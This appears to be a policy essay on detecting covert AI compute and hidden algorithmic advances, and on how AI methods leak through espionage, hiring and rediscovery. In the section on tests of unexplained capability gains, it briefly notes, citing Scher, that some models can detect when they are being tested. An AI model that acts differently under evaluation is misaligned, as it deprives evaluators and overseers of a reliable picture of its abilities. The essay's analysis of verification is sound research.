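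Earlier estimates are of a similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) stresses that this estimate extrapolates from known cases. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

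Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting $0.6 billion of servers to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers smuggling a possible explanation for the $3.2 billion gap, which would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and thinks its tally almost certainly understates the total.

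This evidence makes it likely that smugglers have moved at least a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, but it doesn't show that China has a hidden data centre of that size. The chips passed through many brokers to many buyers, and some buyers were quite open. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation.

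### What a covert project might obtain

A state that wanted chips for a covert project would have to gather them in one programme without revealing the project. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, considered this case in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to limit AI development, and China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The group estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments carry out their plans competently.

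One version of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million. At the present growth rate, the world would reach 200 million around the middle of 2028. The project's share is

$$\frac{500{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%,$$

which is well inside the group's range of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. These are the authors' judgements about a hypothetical agreement, and they say that they remain very uncertain about covert projects.

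With 0.25% of the compute, the project would need 400 days for a calculation that all the world's chips could do in one. But even OpenAI, probably the largest user at the end of 2025, had only about 9% of the total. A developer with the same share of 200 million H100-equivalents would have about 17 million, or 35 times as many as the covert project. A training run that took this developer ten days would take the covert project almost a year.

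Research may not slow down by the same factor, because extra chips usually bring diminishing returns. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to a power $\alpha$. Then the covert project's speed relative to the leading developer's is

$$\left(\frac{1}{35}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The project is 35 times slower if $\alpha$ is 1, but only about six times slower if $\alpha$ is 0.5. The right value is unclear, and it may differ between training runs, experiments and running AI agents that do research.

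The leading developer might also be working under limits. In *Plan A*, an agreement holds back algorithmic progress while the declared stock of chips keeps growing. The AI Futures Project favours this arrangement because algorithms can spread to a covert project but compute can't. If the agreement restrained the declared developers enough, a rival that would otherwise be much slower could gain on them by ignoring it.

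500,000 H100-equivalents is nearly as much compute as xAI owned at the end of 2025. If each unit performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a typical rate for an H100 in a large training run, the project could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about a month. It could not keep up with the largest developers of 2028, but it could match the frontier models of 2025, and build better ones if it also had better methods.

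The AI Futures Project's upper figure of 1.4% is less than half the roughly 3% that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already taken to China. The estimates are compatible because they describe different conditions. The smuggling went on for at least two years under patchy enforcement and left evidence, including indictments. The 1.4% figure assumes strict enforcement and counts only what China could take without being caught. The number of chips a covert project can obtain therefore depends heavily on whether strict enforcement begins before the project starts collecting them.

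### Known chips, unknown uses

A state that leads in AI could use some of the large data centres already on its territory for a secret purpose, so it may not need to smuggle chips. Satellite pictures and sales records don't show who is renting a chip or what it is calculating.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025:

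| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, less than two-fifths of the 16 million that were probably running. The interval for Google DeepMind alone spans 1.5 million, more than twice the median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China. It is wide because Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls the relative size of these three uses "quite unclear" for the big technology companies in general.

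The rental market makes it harder still to tell what chips are used for. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the same 20 million H100-equivalents and subtracts those owned by companies that don't rent them out, those sold to China, and those reserved by American frontier laboratories. That leaves about 9 million available to rent. Even chips at a developer's own site may be used by other companies, since SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

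Developers can also rent computing power in a known data centre abroad, without moving any chips across a border. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home. Someone watching those buildings would have had no reason to connect them with a Chinese developer.

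Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, reports that a new American rule has closed this route. In one of its scenarios, the United States strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The American advantage in compute in 2027 then rises from six to twelve times what Chinese companies can use. This implies that renting, smuggling and licensed H200 sales would otherwise supply about half of the compute available to those companies. Much of that half would be outside China, so a count of Chinese data centres would miss it. The new rule may reduce renting, but it also gives companies that continue a reason to hide behind intermediaries.

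Knowing who uses the chips doesn't tell us whether they are running research experiments, training the next model or answering customers' questions. Counting them in H100-equivalents can also hide how well they suit each job. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their peak speed is low. But the H20 has unusually fast access to memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than the H100 at serving models to users. The count therefore gives a fair idea of how much training these chips allow, but can badly understate how many AI agents they could run.

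OpenAI has disclosed more about its compute than most AI companies. It has published its total power capacity, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI concludes from other reported figures that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the other half to serving customers. In 2024, a larger share went to research and training, and most of that was used for experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI moved the customers' half to research, it would roughly double its research compute without adding buildings or chips, but customers would notice the service slowing down or stopping. A shift of a tenth of the total, or about 170,000 H100-equivalents, would be much easier to pass off as a capacity shortage, and it would equal about a third of the covert project's compute in the AI Futures Project's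 scenario.

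## Whether a rival can tell that an algorithmic advance has been made

A count of chips doesn't show how well their owner uses them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a state could extend its lead by finding a better method, without buying more chips. If nobody has leaked the discovery, a rival has to infer it from side effects, such as the experiments behind the method, changes in what researchers publish and where they work, and differences in the behaviour, price and speed of the models that use it.

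### Small experiments and large tests

Researchers have to test most ideas in machine learning on chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware this takes. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, that were used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the researchers' hardware.

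About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s, and a similar share needed no more than about $10^{21}$ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways to do a mathematically identical calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked.

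Eight H100s fit in one server. If each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the server gets through $10^{21}$ operations in

$$\frac{10^{21}}{8 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 310{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about three and a half days. It draws some 10 kW, less than the typical cannabis grower whom BC Hydro was trying to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses Barnett's result to consider how governments could enforce a ban on some AI research. Scher, who works at the same institute, calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

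Barnett's figures understate the compute that research needs. They leave out failed experiments, later checks at larger scale and the methods that closed laboratories keep secret, and they cover only pretraining. The compute needed is also growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ operations. But that is still a small site. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the cooling equipment of a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

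A small experiment may not show whether an idea is worth using. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas do well in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. The reverse can also happen. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a design that might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations but 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. To learn how an idea performs at large scale, a developer needs a large run on hardware that outsiders can probably see.

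Outsiders can't see the purpose of a training run. Suppose a developer tests a new method with $10^{25}$ operations, about as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. On 170,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, the test would take less than two days. An inspector who recognised the run from the site's power use still would not know whether the method was new. Scher suggests that inspectors could review the code of large training runs, but this would require the developer's cooperation.

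Large tests are a bigger problem for a covert project than for a state with well-known data centres. The same test would take a month on 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is around the size at which a site becomes hard to hide.

### Papers and people

When physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War, their silence was a clue. A rival would learn less from silence in AI because the leading American laboratories already keep many of their methods private, whether or not they have found anything important.

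A rival would learn more if a company that usually publishes its methods stopped doing so. DeepSeek, for example, describes its methods in detail. Barnett counted 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, five of which the company had developed itself. If DeepSeek stopped explaining how it builds its models, outsiders would notice by the next release, but they still wouldn't know whether it had made a discovery, received a government order or decided to protect its business.

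Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects scientific literature as part of its inspections, and he thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. But he expects this to work mainly against people who break the rules openly.

Hiring might reveal more, because few people can do this work. Scher's estimates of their number range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Intelligence services could follow the best-known of these people, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals in financial records, and talk to researchers' acquaintances.

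If several well-known researchers left their jobs for an unnamed employer, a rival might suspect a new project, but it would not learn what they had discovered. A laboratory can also make an advance without hiring anyone. Hiring will become a weaker sign as AI systems do more of the research, and Scher expects a project to need only compute once those systems are good enough at it. There is little public evidence on how well publications or hiring would work as a warning, so these are mostly arguments about what a rival could try.

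### Advances that users can see

Some methods change a product so much that a company can't sell it without revealing that something is new. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest example. Users can see that these models take longer, produce more text and do much better on hard problems.

The change was also visible in test scores. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

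The scores may also show when each company adopted the method. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the index by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up when they began large-scale training of models to reason, and that Anthropic began later. Other people think Anthropic sped up because AI agents were helping with its research. The scores show that something changed at Anthropic, but they fit both explanations.

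Scher proposes a more systematic version of this idea. A tester would look for a "capability gain" that the known inputs can't explain, and treat it as a reason to investigate. The tester needs access to the model, so this fails if the developer keeps the model secret. Scher also concedes that nobody can predict very well how compute, data and methods translate into abilities, and that some models can now detect when someone is testing them.

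Price and speed are weaker evidence. A method that makes a model cheaper to run lets its owner charge less or answer faster, but so do newer chips, a smaller model or a willingness to lose money. The owner can also leave the price unchanged and keep the savings. Prices change for other reasons too. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) links to reports, a day apart, of a 53% price cut on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and increases of 33% and 67% in the two prices of another.

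The price of renting chips might be a broader signal. The essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that compute prices could rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. This makes sense because a better method makes each chip more valuable. But a rise wouldn't show which laboratory had improved its methods, and growing demand from customers would also raise prices.

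### An advance that showed up in the loss

Better pretraining can be much harder to notice from outside. The best evidence is a set of internal measurements that OpenAI released in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use this measure to agree on common limits.

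Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

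$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, and a lower $L$ means better predictions. Researchers also call $L$ the log-perplexity, because perplexity is $e^L$.

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI tested all three models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Since $e^{-0.99} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-0.76} \approx 0.47$, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. This is a geometric mean, so a few very bad guesses pull it down a lot.

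In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then measured how fast the loss had fallen. They fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

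The steep line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports that METR's estimates of the change range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, but even the lowest is large.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so almost all of the improvement must have come from work done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

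### What outsiders knew before November

Public test scores did not reveal the change in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that time in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own. The change would have been hard to notice in OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index. The company's best score rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 155.1 in December, a rate of about 12 points a year, and then to 158.6 by early March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. But each score could be off by two points or more, which is enough to explain the difference between the two rates.

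gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump fits what outsiders already knew. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says it was also fairly common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for the previous two years. The simple explanation gw suggests is that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research and then used computing power it had been unable to use properly before.

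That explanation may well be right, but gw put it together after seeing the data, which is much easier than predicting the data in advance. The most useful hint came from OpenAI's president, and a government programme could forbid its staff to make such remarks.

Other outsiders had reached different conclusions. Raschka had argued in 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, and he welcomed OpenAI's figures as support from a closed laboratory. But the figures suggest that OpenAI's pretraining had made little progress up to the end of 2025. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before OpenAI released the figures, considers test scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices. It concludes that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

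Pachocki wrote that publishing the measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He can't know what a foreign intelligence service had already learned, but analysts working from public evidence seem to have had only a rough idea that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, and no good way to tell by how much.

### Better methods, more chips or better data

Even someone who has the whole record can't tell how much of the fall is due to better methods. Suppose that loss depends only on effective compute, so that

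$$L = g(C \times E),$$

where $C$ is the physical compute in a training run and $E$ is the efficiency of the methods. Ten times as much compute then gives exactly the same loss as a tenfold gain in efficiency. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against the compute used in training, which would help to separate the two.

Estimates of a company's total compute are a poor substitute for knowing how much it used for pretraining. OpenAI's power capacity grew almost tenfold in 2024 and 2025, while its pretraining loss barely changed. An outsider who knew only the power figures would probably have expected the loss to fall. If gw is right, some of that capacity finally went into pretraining in 2026, and part of that year's fall in loss came from chips OpenAI already had.

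The fall could also reflect better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods reduced it by 3.7. Data therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the combined factor of about 44, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a millionth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, and they think data quality may matter less for large models. Their result is still a good reason not to credit every unexplained gain to algorithms.

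Some of the fall might not reflect a general improvement. OpenAI's test text is code, so a model trained on more code might do better on it without being better at other things. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could make the curve look too flat in the years that followed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

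Loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished model useful. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki and released the company's own loss curve. His reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

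Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress doesn't show up in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure they do, even a rival that obtained a developer's loss figures could miss about half of the developer's progress.

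The opposite problem, a large fall in loss that hardly shows in test scores, is harder to explain. Techkoll describes a tentative suggestion from three METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use long answers. The tests let models write as much as they need, so progress in that skill can raise scores while the loss stays flat. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from using long answers better and its later ones from pretraining, the scores could have risen steadily throughout.

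The loss curves published for OpenAI and Anthropic don't show which company is ahead, because the companies tested their models on different texts. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. To compare the two, and to tell how much of the improvement came from methods rather than chips or data, a rival would need to test the models on the same text and know what went into each training run. Each developer keeps that information in its own records, so a rival would have to get into them or find an employee willing to talk.

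## Whether an algorithmic advance can be kept from spreading

A rival that knows a better method exists still has to learn how it works. It might steal the method, hire someone who uses it, read about it in a paper or discover it independently. How long the leader can prevent this depends partly on whether the method can be explained in a sentence or takes a whole team to run.

### What makes a method hard to protect

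Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't count public knowledge as an algorithmic insight unless a company has built it into its own software. They name four properties that affect how well an organisation can protect an insight: size, access, medium and observability. Size matters because one person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a large engineering system. Access means how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers across the company apply them. The medium is where the insight exists, such as source code, a slide or a researcher's head. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from a model's behaviour. Outsiders can easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

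The insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability, meaning how well it works on other models and chips, and its shelf life, meaning how long it gives its owner an advantage. That advantage can last weeks or years, until something better replaces the insight or rivals find it for themselves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an algorithmic insight is and how large or complicated it is. The attention mechanism central to the transformer is one of the most important ideas in the field, yet it is so compact that experts they consulted said something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

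They also give a figure that helps to express an insight's value as time. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of $g$ is worth

$$t = 8 \log_2 g \ \text{months}$$

of ordinary progress. Halving the compute is worth eight months, and cutting it to a tenth is worth about 27. These values are rough, because the trend is a long-run average and probably includes gains from better data.

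### Ideas and know-how

A change to the training procedure that takes three sentences to explain can spread easily. Everyone at the meeting where it came up knows it, and so does anyone who later reads the chat messages. It may work on any large model. Going by Barnett's figures, a rival that hears of it can often test it on a single server. The only natural obstacle to its spread is that outsiders may see no sign of it in the finished model.

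A training pipeline, the software and procedures that turn raw data into a finished model, spreads less easily. It may contain tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise. Many engineers need access to it, but most work on only a part, and much of it may suit only the company's own chips and data. Its size gives less protection against someone who can copy files, because that much code takes up only a few megabytes. But the thief would still have to make it work on different machines, without the people who know why each setting was chosen and what to do when a run fails.

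Know-how should therefore be harder to transfer than ideas, and experience in other industries supports this. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, gives the example of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

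There is some evidence of the same thing in AI. The main ideas behind pretraining have been public for years, yet by gw's account OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its own pretraining. DeepSeek's costs also suggest how much work it can take to turn the ideas into a finished recipe. The company said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. DeepSeek surely used that hardware for other work too, but anyone who obtained the finished recipe could skip many of the failed experiments.

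The need for practical know-how is a much lower barrier for a rival that already trains large models. Such a rival has its own pipeline and experienced staff, so it may lack only the idea. Know-how therefore protects a lead mainly against states that are well behind, and much less against China.

### How methods get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to find out how insights might leak. Twenty experts, ten in person and ten remote, rated how feasible each kind of theft would be for attackers of different strengths. Nearly all were security specialists, and the study lists only one with expertise in AI research, so the results are probably a better guide to how spies work than to how much secrecy would slow research.

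The study identifies 44 ways to obtain an insight, in nine categories:

| Category | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Deceiving staff, or finding exposed passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Defeating the system that checks users |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding badly configured systems or less secure copies |
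| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Leaks through coding assistants and other models |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, planted job candidates, former employees |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Surveillance and eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 9 | Stolen devices, break-ins, reading over a shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Compromised suppliers and software components |

Thirty-eight of these come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The other six are new, mostly because people can see or hear an insight and pass it on. The six include drawing a researcher out in conversation and watching an office from outside.

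The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spies who work through people. They also thought several methods were feasible even for an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. These methods, which include finding exposed passwords and learning from former employees, succeed because of the defender's mistakes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar complaint much more bluntly in 2024. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that researchers gossiped about their work at San Francisco parties and that anyone could look in through the office windows. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, but he thought only dozens at each laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough.

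Aschenbrenner believed the laboratories could guard their secrets better, and he pointed to trading firms such as Jane Street. People at these firms had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms keep their secrets. This suggests that a private company can protect a compact idea. But a trading firm doesn't sell the public a product that depends on its methods, and firms that have lost their secrets are less likely to be cited as examples.

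Laboratories publish little about their internal security, so outsiders can't tell how much it has changed since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already have the basic protections, but they did not inspect any of the developers.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers the following week (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026), and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights or source code. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). They also allege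 that a Saudi military official bought his family's plane tickets out of the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

These allegations have not been proven in court. If they are true, OpenAI's security was mixed. The room had no camera when the engineer planted the recorder, and he had been near the room about six times in September without any authority to use it. But OpenAI says it found the device within days and used its own AI models to trace it to him. A laboratory as careless as those Aschenbrenner described might never have found it, and the number of undetected recorders elsewhere is unknown. A recorder would be nearly useless for stealing a pipeline, though well suited to stealing a compact idea.

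### Employees who leave

The best-documented prosecution so far is of Linwei Ding, who worked at Google from 2019 to 2023 and founded an AI company in China during that time. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he took thousands of pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology.

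In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions but kept those for stealing trade secrets. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that it did not prove Ding had colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

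Ding's documents described computing systems for AI, so they were closer to a pipeline than to a compact idea. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. This is weak evidence that the investors cared more about his experience than about documents, since he could hardly have advertised stolen files.

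The case doesn't show how often such thefts succeed, because only thieves who get caught reach court, and disorganised ones are presumably easier to catch. The law also works slowly. Ding took the material in 2022 and 2023 and was sentenced about three years later. Many insights would have lost their value by then, and a prosecution cannot remove a rival's knowledge of a method it has already learned.

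An employee can also take a method to a new job without taking any documents. It is hard to separate hiring an expert from acquiring what the expert knows, and companies have begun to fight over this in court. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes a lawsuit Apple filed in July 2026 accusing OpenAI of a campaign to steal its trade secrets, partly through recruitment. The dispute is about hardware rather than algorithms, and Apple has yet to prove its claims.

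When a researcher moves between two American laboratories, the methods they know stay in the country, but more people are then able to take those methods abroad. China also recruits directly. Lohn describes incentives, such as the Thousand Talents programme for experts abroad, and coercion, such as Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people return to China. He argues that American policies that drove away foreign researchers have helped Chinese recruitment. If so, a government that treats foreign staff mainly as a security risk could lose some of its know-how to other countries.

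### Publication and rediscovery

Publication can spread a method to every rival at once, but it is also the easiest route to close. Most of the innovations Barnett counted in DeepSeek's V3 model came from outside the company. According to Aschenbrenner, the leading American laboratories had stopped publishing their advances by 2024. DeepSeek still describes its methods in detail, so American laboratories can read about them while revealing little in return.

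Companies also disclose methods by accident. Lohn mentions that a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 exposed a routine the company was using to sabotage models whose makers tried to copy its product.

Even if nobody leaks or publishes a method, a rival may find it independently. Reasoning models are a well-known recent example. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, R1, is dated 22 January 2025, about four months later, and R1 was competitive with leading American models on several tests.

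Those four months are only a rough measure of how long rediscovery took. OpenAI had the method before it released o1-preview, so the secret lasted more than four months. DeepSeek may have started work before September, and OpenAI has accused it of training on the answers of OpenAI's models, a form of distillation. Still, the case shows how quickly a capable rival can follow once a product has revealed that an approach works. But if nostalgebraist reads the test scores correctly, Anthropic did not begin large-scale training of this kind until about a year after OpenAI, though it could see the same product.

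A method that leaves no trace in a product might stay secret longer, because rivals don't know there is anything to look for. There is little evidence either way, since outsiders can't date a discovery that its owner has never announced.

A simple model shows how leaks and rediscovery combine. Suppose that $n$ people know a method, that each has a probability $p$ of giving it away in a given year, and that rivals would find it independently at an average rate of $r$ times a year. If these risks are constant and independent, the method stays secret for an average of about

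$$T = \frac{1}{np + r} \ \text{years}.$$

Suppose 3,000 people know a method, in line with Aschenbrenner's "thousands", and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, a figure invented for illustration. If rivals would need a year on average to find the method themselves, it stays secret for an average of three months. Reducing the number of people to 30 extends this to almost twelve months. If rivals would need only four months, as with R1, the same reduction extends it from two months to just under four. Further security would then add almost nothing, because rivals would usually find the method before it leaked.

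Aschenbrenner expected more from secrecy. He thought American laboratories could gain an advantage equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much compute if they protected their secrets, and predicted that otherwise key breakthroughs would leak to China within two years. A tenfold advantage would equal about 27 months of progress at the rate given earlier. In April 2026, Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. Public evidence doesn't show whether the gap is this small because the secrets leaked, because Chinese researchers found the methods themselves, or because the methods were worth less than Aschenbrenner thought.

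Aschenbrenner quotes a more extreme view from the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If that were true, the remaining half-year gap would have to come from China's shortage of chips, its data or the difficulty of putting other people's methods into practice. This is possible, but it would mean that stolen insights are much less useful without the people who developed them.

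### What stronger protection costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources, up to | How insights are separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | No special separation |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share only what others need |
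| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments with access lists |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

The study puts insiders and criminal groups together because an insider has far less money but already has access. Even for the fifth level, the study says only that someone "could plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

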